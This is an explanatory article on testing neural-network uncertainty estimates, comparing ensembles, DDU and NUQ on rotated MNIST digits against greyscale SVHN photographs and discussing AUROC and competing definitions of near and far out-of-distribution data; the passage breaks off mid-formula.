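# Rotated MNIST against SVHN as a test of uncertainty under small and large distribution shifts

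## What are the images, the classifier and the uncertainty scores in this test?

A neural network trained to sort images into ten classes will put any image into one of the ten, even a kind of image that was not in its training data. Uncertainty estimation methods therefore compute a score for each label, which should be low when the label is probably right and high when it is unreliable. Researchers often try new methods on handwritten digits first, because the images are small and the networks train quickly. In one such test, they train the network only on upright digits, then mix rotated digits with photographs of house numbers and sort all the images by uncertainty. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* as a harder version of a routine test with upright digits. Ensembles of networks,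 usually a strong method, did worse on it than methods based on the density of the training data.

### The images

The upright digits come from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, 0 to 9. Its makers mixed the handwriting of US Census Bureau employees with that of high school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 brightness values. The digit is light on a black background, with a margin around it.

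To turn a digit by an angle θ, a program goes through the pixels of the new image one at a time, rotates each position backwards about the centre, and looks up the brightness at that spot in the original. With coordinates measured from the centre, the new pixel at (u, v) takes its value from

$$x = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta, \qquad y = -u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta.$$

Each pixel in the rotated image takes its value from a spot in the original that nearly always falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. It can copy the nearest pixel, which leaves jagged edges, or average the four surrounding pixels, weighted by closeness, which softens the stroke a little. The corners of the rotated image correspond to areas outside the original, and the program usually fills them with black. This fill matches the background of an MNIST digit, but a photograph rotated the same way would have four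 visible black wedges.

Kotelevskii and colleagues made 10,000 test digits, each rotated by a random angle between 30 and 45 degrees. A point ten pixels from the centre moves about 5 pixels at 30 degrees and nearly 8 at 45, which is more than the width of most strokes. Their description of the set omits the interpolation rule and the direction of rotation. This probably matters little, although interpolation also blurs the image, and an uncertainty score could respond to the blur as well as to the rotation.

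The house numbers come from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* as a harder benchmark than MNIST. It holds over 600,000 labelled digits from Google Street View photographs of cities in various countries: 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 extra digits that are somewhat easier. In the cropped version, every digit is resized to fill a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The digits are 9 to 403 pixels tall in the original photographs, so resizing enlarges some and shrinks others. The crops are square and most digits are narrow, so parts of neighbouring digits, which Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* calls distractors, can show at the sides. Most SVHN digits are printed on signs, in many fonts and colours, and photographed under uneven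 light, often with blur. Netzer and colleagues contrast them with the "clean, isolated, quasi-binary" characters of MNIST, in which almost every pixel is black or white. People read about 98% of the SVHN crops correctly.

An MNIST classifier takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so Kotelevskii and colleagues converted 10,000 colour images from SVHN to greyscale and shrank them from 32 by 32 pixels to 28 by 28. This cuts each image from 3,072 numbers to 784. The converted photographs still look different from MNIST digits. Their backgrounds are mid-grey, the digit may be darker than its surroundings, and parts of neighbouring digits are still visible. Checking only whether the corners are black would probably separate most of these photographs from MNIST digits, rotated or not. Any difficulty in the test must therefore come from how a trained classifier processes the images.

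### From pixels to ten probabilities

The classifier is a small convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a window, here 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. The weights stay the same everywhere, so one window responds to the same bit of edge wherever it occurs. A layer applies many windows side by side, and the next layer treats their outputs as its own input image. The network of Kotelevskii and colleagues has three such layers. Each has a one-pixel border of padding, so that the windows reach the edge, and a batch normalisation step follows it to keep the numbers in a steady range. What comes out at the end is a long list of numbers, the features $h$. A final linear layer turns them into ten scores called logits, one for each digit $k$:

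$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

The weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$ come from training. Researchers often use "features" more broadly, for the numbers at any chosen layer, and then the logits count as features too. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

On held-out upright digits the most probable class is the right one 99% of the time.

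The softmax formula has no output for "none of these". The ten probabilities always sum to 1, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more, whatever the image. The formula also discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to all ten leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose one image gets a logit of 10 for the digit 7 and 4 for each of the others, while a second image gets −2 for the 7 and −8 for each of the others. The second image matches every digit poorly, and the 7 least poorly, but both images are classified as a 7 with probability 0.978.

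This happens with real classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier and found that the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the fast growth of the exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the output. Rotation can have the same effect. *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which slightly rotating a "1" lowers the classifier's confidence from 99% to 74%, but rotating it 90 degrees makes the classifier predict a 7 with 99% probability. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trace such cases to extrapolation. Beyond the training data, no examples constrain the function whose output goes into the softmax, and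 the softmax can turn that output into a probability close to 1.

### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of shift

A hastily written 4 whose top nearly closes may pass for a 9. More training images would not settle which it is, and uncertainty of this sort, which lies in the data, is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Kotelevskii and colleagues give the distinction an exact form. Let $R(x)$ be the probability that the trained classifier mislabels an image $x$, and $R^*(x)$ the same probability for the best classifier possible. Then

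$$R(x) = R^*(x) + \big(R(x) - R^*(x)\big), \qquad R^*(x) = 1 - \max_k P(Y = k \mid x).$$

The term $R^*(x)$ is aleatoric, since even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would not remove it. The bracketed term is the excess error of the actual classifier and measures epistemic uncertainty. A neatly written 7 rotated by 40 degrees is still easy for a person to read, so its $R^*$ is small, and if the classifier tends to get it wrong, nearly all of the risk is epistemic. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for real images, because the true probabilities are unknown, so every method estimates or replaces them.

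Under covariate shift, the distribution of the images changes between training and test, but the probability of each label given the image, $P(Y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more loosely, for altered test images whose true label is still one of the training classes. Under semantic shift, the test images belong to classes that were not in the training data. Rotating digits by 30 to 45 degrees fits the definition of covariate shift well, but a 180-degree rotation would not, because it turns a 6 into a 9 and makes the original label wrong.

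SVHN's photographs of house numbers show the same ten digits that the MNIST classifier learned. Kotelevskii and colleagues nonetheless count them as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning from a source other than the training distribution. This is reasonable as long as the term refers to an image's source and not its label. Ovadia and colleagues used SVHN as foreign data for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and there the house numbers do lie outside the classes the classifier learned.

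### The scores and the AUROC

The simplest uncertainty score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, which is the largest of the ten probabilities. A low value indicates high uncertainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline, and according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also introduced the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". Kotelevskii and colleagues think the score captures only aleatoric uncertainty, which would explain its overconfidence far from the training data.

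Predictive entropy uses all ten probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k.$$

The entropy is 0 when one digit has all the probability and reaches its highest value, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, when all ten digits are equally probable. The confident 7 of the earlier example has an entropy of about 0.15. Two images can have the same maximum probability but different entropies. If the maximum is 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when a second digit has the other half, but 1.79 when the other nine digits share it equally. In practice the two scores rank images similarly. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a close relative of entropy, the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, and its detection results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability.

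Researchers usually compare uncertainty scores using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on a chosen threshold between "certain" and "uncertain". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random image from the group that should be uncertain scores higher than a random image from the other group, with ties counting half. For example, if three digits score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three photographs, which should be more uncertain, score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, the photograph scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

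AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can be badly overconfident and still detect foreign images well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier gave Gaussian noise 91% confidence, but the noise could still be separated from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because the real digits tended to receive higher confidence. Letters in printed typefaces were harder to separate, with 92% average confidence and an AUROC of 0.85. Hendrycks and Gimpel add that AUROC is less than ideal when one group far outnumbers the other, but this test compares equal groups of 10,000 digits and 10,000 photographs.

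### How rotated digits came into uncertainty research

Rotated digits were first used to test learning. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*, built a dataset called mnist-rot by rotating each digit by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, with 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing. The models were trained on rotated digits and scored by classification error, so the rotation was not a distribution shift. Gal and Ghahramani used rotation to study uncertainty on a single digit. They trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on ordinary MNIST with dropout, which switches off units at random, and kept dropout on at test time so that repeated passes over one image gave different answers. They ran 100 passes on each of twelve images of a "1" at increasing angles. The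 network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Around the changes of label, the logits of different digits overlapped from pass to pass, a sign of uncertainty that a single softmax output could have hidden. One digit illustrates this well but cannot show how often it happens. By 2019, Ovadia and colleagues were evaluating classifiers on MNIST test data rotated by increasing angles, alongside digits shifted sideways, and could compare the average performance of whole methods.

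The practice then became routine. *Implicit Variational Inference for High-Dimensional Posteriors* (2023) refers to a "Rotated MNIST benchmark" and credits it to Daxberger and colleagues (2021). *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) plots mean predictive entropy against angle, explicitly assuming that a larger angle means a larger shift. That assumption cannot hold for a full rotation. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) rotates the test digits through 360 degrees in steps of 10, and every model's accuracy rises again near 180 degrees, presumably because a 0, a 1 or an 8 looks much the same upside down.

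Judging by accuracy, the assumption is safer for moderate angles. *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (2023) reports that a single network trained on upright digits classifies 97% correctly with no rotation, 87% at 20 degrees, 72% at 30, 53% at 40 and 25% at 60. The network of Kotelevskii and colleagues starts from 99% and may hold up somewhat better, but in their range of 30 to 45 degrees a classifier of this kind probably still gets many digits right and misreads a large share.

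## What happens when SVHN is compared first with upright digits and then with rotated ones?

Kotelevskii and colleagues used their MNIST network to rank two mixtures of images. One had 10,000 upright digits and 10,000 SVHN photographs, and the other had 10,000 rotated digits and the same photographs. This experiment was in the main text of an early draft, but it takes up about half a page of an appendix in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

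They compared five uncertainty scores. Maximum probability and predictive entropy, both from the single network, are simple baselines. The deep ensemble's score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities from five networks of the same design with different random seeds. DDU, which they chose as the most successful single-network method, scores an image by how rare its features are under one Gaussian per digit class. The fifth score is the epistemic part of the estimate from their own method, NUQ, which grows where training images with similar features are scarce.

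Kotelevskii and colleagues used the network's ten logits as features, so a density score and a softmax score can be computed from the same ten numbers and still rank the images differently. NUQ has a setting for how far away a training image can be and still count as similar. They tuned NUQ without using the SVHN photographs or the rotated digits, choosing the value of this setting that best classified the training data.

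### Reading the curve

For each method, they sorted all 20,000 images from most certain to most uncertain and counted the SVHN photographs along the way. Let $S(k)$ be the number of photographs among the $k$ most certain images. The plot shows $S(k)$ against $k$. A perfect score puts every digit ahead of every photograph, so the count stays at zero for the first 10,000 images and then goes up by one with each further image:

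$$S^*(k) = \max(0,\; k - 10{,}000).$$

A random order would give a nearly straight line from the bottom left to the top right, since about half the images at any point would be photographs. Lower curves are better, and all curves end at the same place because the final count includes all 10,000 photographs.

Eight images are enough to see how this works. Suppose that a method ranks four rotated digits (R) and four SVHN photographs (S) as follows:

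| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | R | R | S | R | R | S | S | S |
| Photographs so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ideal count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one digit and one photograph. The photograph in third place comes before two digits that it should follow, and the other 14 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. The same number comes out of the curve. The actual counts add up to 12 and the ideal counts to 10, and the difference of 2 is the number of misordered pairs. This holds in general. With $n$ digits and $m$ photographs, and no ties,

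$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{k=1}^{n+m}\big(S(k) - S^*(k)\big).$$

The area between a method's curve and the ideal one therefore measures how far its AUROC falls short of 1.

The curve also distinguishes between mistakes that give the same AUROC. The order R R R S S R S S has two misordered pairs, like the ranking in the table, so its AUROC is also 0.875. But here one digit looks more uncertain than two of the photographs, whereas in the table one photograph looks more certain than two of the digits. In a system that sends uncertain images to a person, the mistake in the table risks letting a strange image through, while the other wastes the person's time on a digit. On the curve, the count for the table's ranking starts to rise at the third image, two places too early. The count for the other ranking starts to rise at the fourth, one place too early, and stalls at the sixth.

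### The results

When SVHN was compared with upright digits, the ensemble, DDU and NUQ all came close to the ideal curve. Maximum probability and entropy from the single network did less well, though Kotelevskii and colleagues still call the entropy result good. With three methods nearly perfect and even the simplest baseline doing well, the test left little room to show which method was best, so the researchers went on to rotated digits.

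When SVHN was compared with rotated digits, NUQ still separated the two almost perfectly, according to the paper. DDU's curve was nearly indistinguishable from NUQ's, and the ensemble did worse than both. The paper's discussion of this comparison leaves out maximum probability and entropy, so it doesn't show whether averaging five networks still helped compared with using one.

They had expected the task to be harder because rotated digits differ from the images that the network trained on. That difference could make the task harder for any method, but it doesn't explain why the ensemble's performance fell more than DDU's and NUQ's. They introduce the ensemble's result with "interestingly" but don't explain it.

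Both comparisons use the same photographs of house numbers and the same trained networks, so each photograph keeps its score and only the digits change. The ensemble's curve can therefore only have become worse because rotation raised the scores of many digits into the range of the photographs. The ensemble's five networks must have given some rotated digits an averaged prediction as spread out as the one they gave some photographs. The two eight-image rankings show why the shape of the ensemble's curve would matter, but the written account does not describe it. Many rotated digits may have moved slightly past the least uncertain photographs, or a smaller number may have moved past nearly all of them.

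The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the good curves of DDU and NUQ. Both methods may also have given rotated digits much higher uncertainty than upright ones, and their curves would still be near the ideal as long as the house-number photographs scored higher still. The experiment therefore shows only that density-based uncertainty is lower for rotated digits than for house numbers, not that it is low for rotated digits.

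The ensemble's uncertainty can still be useful despite its poor curve here. Kotelevskii and colleagues sorted the rotated digits alone by uncertainty to see whether the misread ones came last. The ensemble did about as well as NUQ, and DDU did clearly worse than NUQ.

### How large is the gap?

Kotelevskii and colleagues give no AUROC for either comparison, and differences between good methods are hard to judge from this kind of plot. With 10,000 images in each group, there are 100 million pairs, so an AUROC of 0.99 means that a million pairs are misordered. On a plot 20,000 images wide and 10,000 high, the resulting gap between the curve and the ideal covers only 0.5% of the area.

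If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, about 500 photographs would be among the 10,000 most certain images at an AUROC of 0.99, and about 730 at 0.98. At the 10,000th image, the two plotted curves would therefore be 230 images apart on an axis that runs to 10,000. That gap is easy to miss, even though the method with the lower AUROC makes twice as many ranking errors. Real scores are not distributed so neatly, but the curves for DDU and NUQ could plausibly differ by this much and still look "almost identical". The ensemble's gap is presumably larger, since it was noticed by eye.

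They do report numbers for larger datasets. They trained a bigger network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and tested how well each method could separate its test images from SVHN. The AUROC was 0.829 for the ensemble, 0.896 for DDU and 0.897 for NUQ. They repeated this with three training seeds, and the standard deviations were 0.009 for the ensemble and 0.016 for the other two, so the gap between the ensemble and the other methods is several times the spread. The ensemble also scored below DDU and NUQ on the two other foreign datasets they tried with this network.

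This makes the ranking on rotated digits more believable, because the same order appears where it was measured properly. It also suggests that rotation is not the only possible cause of that order, since the ensemble also trailed on CIFAR-100, where the test images had no added shift. A classifier with 100 classes, many of them similar, is probably unsure about a fair number of ordinary test images, so their entropy overlaps with that of foreign ones. Rotation may have much the same effect on an MNIST classifier.

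The methods rank differently on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of objects from the ImageNet photograph collection. NUQ reached an AUROC of 0.995 there, the ensemble scored 0.844, and DDU scored lower than the ensemble.

The MNIST comparisons include no measure of spread over seeds. A small network trained twice on the same digits can reach 99% accuracy both times and still respond differently to images unlike any in its training set. An ensemble averages out some of this variation, but DDU and NUQ each depend on one network. The three CIFAR-100 runs give some reassurance, but they use a different network and different images.

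### Was the comparison fair to the ensemble?

The result for the ensemble depends on how Kotelevskii and colleagues turned five predictions into one number. The entropy of the average is high when the members disagree, but also when every member is individually unsure. Mutual information is a common alternative that counts only the disagreement. They tried both on ImageNet, together with two other scores, and kept entropy because it performed better on average in their experiments. In the ensemble results they publish, the margin over mutual information is thin, and the two scores have opposite strengths:

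| Ensemble score | ImageNet-O (classes absent from training) | ImageNet-R (new renditions of known classes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 0.519 | 0.844 | 0.682 |
| Mutual information | 0.591 | 0.761 | 0.676 |

Each AUROC measures how well the score separates the shifted images from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Mutual information was better than entropy at picking out unknown classes and worse at picking out known classes in an unusual style. Being less sensitive to known classes in an unusual form helps when the task is to rank rotated digits below SVHN, so an ensemble scored by mutual information might have done better in the digit test. The analogy is loose, though, because the SVHN photographs also show known classes in an unusual form.

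*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU, 2021) used mutual information instead of entropy as the epistemic score of a five-member ensemble. In its experiments, which trained networks on increasingly large subsets of a digit dataset and of CIFAR-10, the rarity of an image's features correlated strongly with the ensemble's mutual information. If the two also correlate on rotated digits, part of the gap that Kotelevskii and colleagues saw comes from their use of entropy rather than from ensembles themselves. They could have computed mutual information without any new training, since they already had the five sets of probabilities.

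The number of networks is a less likely explanation. On CIFAR-100, Kotelevskii and colleagues varied the ensemble's size from two to ten networks, and its AUROC against SVHN stayed between 0.823 and 0.829.

The ensemble may also have been trained differently from DDU and NUQ. For those two methods, they used spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by an estimate of the most the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, to keep the distances between features meaningful. Their description of the ensemble doesn't mention spectral normalisation. But they build the ensemble from five "base models", and elsewhere they write that they train the base model with spectral normalisation, so the members may have had it too. If they did not, the comparison reflects differences in both training and scoring.

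On CIFAR-100, removing spectral normalisation lowered DDU's AUROC against SVHN from 0.896 to 0.887 and NUQ's from 0.897 to 0.868, but both stayed well above the ensemble's 0.829. The effect was not measured in a three-layer network for digits, where it could be larger or smaller.

DDU and NUQ agree closely and both beat the ensemble, but these may not be two independent results. NUQ needs an estimate of how densely the training images fill each region of the feature space, and one option that Kotelevskii and colleagues offer is one Gaussian per class, as in DDU. With this option and logits as features, the two methods had identical AUROCs of 0.882 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. When NUQ used kernels instead, it scored 0.847 or 0.867, depending on the kernel. Kotelevskii and colleagues do not state which option they used for MNIST. If they used the Gaussians, the matching curves come from nearly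 the same measurement.

### One range of angles and no replication

All the rotated digits in the test were turned by 30 to 45 degrees. At small angles the result must approach the one for upright digits, where the ensemble was nearly perfect, so the ensemble's curve must depart from the ideal somewhere between 0 and 45 degrees. Knowing whether this happens gradually or over a few degrees would help a lot in identifying the cause. Beyond 45 degrees, the density methods may start to fail as well. Testing at every 5 or 10 degrees would have taken little compute, since it needs no new training.

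For CIFAR-100, Kotelevskii and colleagues list the number of passes through the data, the optimiser and the learning rates. For MNIST, they describe the layers and the accuracy, and refer readers to their public code for further details. They do not say whether the training digits were randomly rotated or shifted by small amounts, a common way to improve accuracy. If they were, a digit rotated by 30 degrees would be less novel than it seems.

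No one appears to have published a replication of the comparison between rotated digits and SVHN, but some experiments test parts of it. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) rotated MNIST test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20 and scored them by the density of the network's internal features, using several Gaussians per class. The test included no SVHN photographs, and the score was meant to flag the rotated digits. Density in the early layers flagged shifted images sooner than density in the late ones. Kotelevskii and colleagues took their features from the last layer, where, by this finding, a rotated digit should look least unusual. With features from an earlier layer, rotated digits might have scored closer to the SVHN photographs, although the photographs' scores would probably have risen too.

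*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on brain signals from people who imagine moving parts of their body. Across its datasets, DDU scored 0.089 below deep ensembles, with a standard error of 0.011. Brain signals are noisy and have little in common with handwritten digits, so this does not contradict the MNIST result, but an advantage for feature density in one small test on digits is weak evidence about which method will do better on other data.

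## Are rotated digits and SVHN really "near" and "far", and which should be flagged?

Researchers use "near" and "far" in several ways. By appearance, rotated digits are near because they look only slightly different from the training images, and SVHN photographs are far because they look very different. Under one influential definition, however, neither set is out-of-distribution. The uncertainty score a rotated digit should get therefore depends on the definition.

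### What "near" and "far" measure

"Near" and "far" most often describe how similar the classes in two datasets are. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, call out-of-distribution data near if it is similar in meaning to the training data and far if it is unrelated. For a classifier trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, the other objects in CIFAR-100 are near and the house numbers in SVHN are far.

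To grade pairs of datasets, they use the confusion log probability (CLP), a measure from Winkens and colleagues (2020). The calculation averages the probabilities that $N$ networks give to a known class $k$ for a foreign image $x$, then averages over the foreign test set $D$ and takes the logarithm:

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(k \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{CLP}_k = \log\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} c_k(x)\Big).$$

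A value closer to zero means that foreign images are easier to mistake for class $k$. Keshtmand and colleagues used three networks and give the lowest and highest values over the known classes:

| Known classes | Foreign images | CLP, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −4.80 to −3.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −7.25 to −6.27 |
| MNIST | KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | −7.29 to −6.88 |
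| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | −7.26 to −7.15 |

With natural logarithms, −3.53 corresponds to an average probability of about 3%, and −7.2 to less than 0.1%. Values this low are possible only if the networks could also assign probability to classes outside the known ones. If the ten digits were the only classes, their probabilities would sum to 1, so at least one digit would average 10% or more, or −2.3 on this scale. The networks presumably learned the classes of both datasets together, and the measure shows how often they still mix them up.

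Keshtmand and colleagues set the border between near and far by hand, at −6.5. They treat CIFAR-10 and SVHN as a far pair, although the values for this pair fall on both sides of the border.

The measure doesn't work for rotated digits because it counts any probability on a known class as confusion. For a rotated 7 or a photographed 7, the known class is the right answer. One could make "rotated 7" a separate class, but networks trained that way would probably distinguish rotated digits from upright ones most of the time, and the measure might then rate the rotated digits as "far".

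*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "near" for small covariate shifts and "far" for large ones. Its near shifts from ImageNet are ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs collected by the original procedure, and GenImage, which has pictures of the same classes made by image generators. Its far shifts are ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sketches, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur or weather effects. This usage suits the digit test best, because SVHN and the rotated digits show the same ten classes, and SVHN looks less like the original MNIST than the rotated digits do.

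They add that the distinction reflects how hard a shift is to detect and is not a strict measurement. But in their own results on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, four of the five methods they compared with their own detected the near shift better than the far one. Dist-PU, for example, had an AUROC of 0.998 on the near shift and 0.895 on the far one.

A stricter measure appears in their mathematics. The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, and with equal numbers of original and shifted images, no detector can have an error rate below

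$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{total variation}).$$

This distance would be almost the same for rotated MNIST and SVHN. The greyscale SVHN photographs have almost no overlap with MNIST, so their distance is close to 1. Few upright digits lean by 30 to 45 degrees, so the distance for the rotated digits would also be close to 1, except for round 0s and slanted 1s. If SVHN is much farther from MNIST than the rotated digits are, the difference must be in the classifier's features, because an ideal detector could tell either set from MNIST about equally well.

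A third usage defines near and far by how well detectors perform. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, sorts out-of-distribution datasets by meaning when the known classes come from CIFAR, which makes SVHN far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so for ImageNet it calls a dataset near if detectors do badly on it, which makes near data harder than far data by definition.

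### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should flag only new classes and accept both ordinary test images and covariate-shifted images of known classes. They reason that a classifier should generalise beyond its training images, so a detector that rejects every change of appearance works against the classifier's purpose.

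Their digit benchmark uses a network trained on MNIST, as Kotelevskii and colleagues did, but treats SVHN in the opposite way, placing its 26,032 test images in the group to accept. That group also includes 9,298 digits from American mail (USPS). The near group to flag consists of notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and Fashion-MNIST, because their backgrounds resemble MNIST's. The far group consists of textures, objects and scenes. Fashion-MNIST is near in this benchmark, although it is far by its confusion log probability.

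The benchmark contains no rotated digits, but under its rule a detector should also accept them, at least when the rotation is small enough that the label still holds. A test of rotated digits against SVHN would then compare two groups that the detector should accept.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to ImageNet, calling shifted images in-distribution because they belong to known classes. But their formal definition counts a distribution as out-of-distribution (OOD) when nearly all of it lies where the training distribution has almost no probability. Greyscale SVHN images meet that condition for an MNIST classifier, so SVHN is OOD under the formal definition even though the label rule makes it in-distribution.

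### Three tests with different goals

Three pairs of image groups are possible with upright digits, rotated digits and SVHN, and each gives a test with its own goal:

- **Upright against SVHN:** the photographs should look more uncertain than ordinary digits.
- **Rotated against SVHN:** the photographs should look more uncertain than rotated digits, so a low score for a rotated digit is good.
- **Upright against rotated:** the rotated digits should look more uncertain than upright ones, so a high score for a rotated digit is good.

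Kotelevskii and colleagues compared SVHN with each kind of digit, and feature density beat the ensemble when the digits were rotated. But feature density might do badly at distinguishing rotated digits from upright ones, which is the relevant test for someone who wants a warning about rotated digits.

A small model shows how the goals conflict. Suppose that a method's scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each group. The difference between two random scores, one from each group, then has variance 2. If $d$ is the gap between the two means and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the higher group wins is

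$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Let upright digits have a mean score of 0 and SVHN a mean of 5, and place the rotated digits at 2 or at 4:

| Test | Rotated digits at 2 | Rotated digits at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Upright against SVHN | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Rotated against SVHN | 0.983 | 0.760 |
| Upright against rotated | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Moving the rotated digits from 2 to 4 makes them much easier to tell from upright digits and much harder to tell from SVHN photographs, but it does not affect the test of upright digits against SVHN. When the rotated digits are halfway, at 2.5, both tests that involve them give 0.961. Moving only the rotated digits from there improves one test and worsens the other, so a method can improve on both only by pushing SVHN farther away. With SVHN at 10 and the rotated digits at 5, both tests would give 0.9998.

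So a ranking can satisfy both goals if the scores are spread widely enough, with upright digits first, rotated digits next and photographs last, but a yes-or-no decision can't, because any threshold puts most rotated digits on one side. With the means at 0, 2 and 5, a threshold of 3.5 flags 93% of the photographs and 7% of the rotated digits. Lowering it to 1 flags 84% of the rotated digits, but also 16% of the upright ones.

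### Accept them, flag them, or flag only the errors

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting shifted images. First, a person sorting pictures into dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and a detector should match such judgements. Second, a system usually withholds its prediction for a flagged image, or at least marks it as unreliable. Flagging blurry images can therefore discard correct predictions from a classifier that has learned to handle blur.

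The same holds for moderately rotated digits. The network in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* classified 53% of digits correctly at a rotation of 40 degrees. A detector that flagged every digit at that angle would therefore reject slightly more right answers than wrong ones, but if it accepted them all, nearly half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Gabetni and colleagues argue that detecting the shift itself is often useful. In finance, healthcare or sensor systems, a gradual change in the inputs can be the first sign that predictions are becoming unreliable, and detecting AI-generated images often depends on small differences in distribution. They also point out that covariate shift leaves the best possible classifier unchanged, but a trained classifier was fitted only to the old images and may do worse on new ones. The owner of a scanner mounted at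 an angle would want to know about the rotation even if most digits were still classified correctly.

The argument for flagging shifted images is strongest when a system monitors a stream of images, because a warning can go to whoever looks after the scanner while the predictions continue. The argument for accepting them applies to single decisions, where flagging an image means giving no answer. Separating the two uses would resolve much of the disagreement, but a system can't do that with a single uncertainty score and a single threshold.

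A compromise is to flag only the images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call this failure detection and contrast it with new-class detection, which depends only on an image's label. Under failure detection, a correctly classified image counts as in-distribution, whatever its source, and a misclassified one counts as OOD. Whether a rotated 7 is OOD then depends on the network, and retraining with a different seed may change the result.

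This definition suits the digit test well in one respect, since it treats SVHN and rotated digits alike. One drawback is that a network guessing among ten digits is right by luck about one time in ten, and failure detection would count those images as familiar. The definition also doesn't help someone who wants to collect examples of a new kind of image that the classifier happens to read correctly.

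### How detectors treat shifted images

The scores that were standard in 2022 performed badly on the full-spectrum digit benchmark. The maximum softmax probability separated digits from notMNIST letters with an AUROC of 0.888 when only upright digits had to be accepted, but this fell to 0.325 when SVHN and USPS digits had to be accepted too.

An AUROC for a mixed group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their sizes. Upright digits make up 22% of the 45,330 images the network should accept. If both figures come from the same network, this weighting implies that a letter looked more uncertain than a shifted digit in only about 17% of pairs, so the network was usually less confident on real digits from other datasets than on letters.

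Yang and colleagues also tried a score that uses only the means and standard deviations of the first layer's outputs, which mostly describe an image's style. When the test included no shifted digits, this score reached at least 0.998 on every foreign dataset. A method can therefore do well on the ordinary benchmark without recognizing digits, just as checking for black corners would probably separate SVHN from MNIST.

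Their remedy, called SEM, subtracts the style from the rest. It treats the features $x$ as a part $x_s$ that carries meaning and an independent part $x_n$ that carries style, which gives

$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

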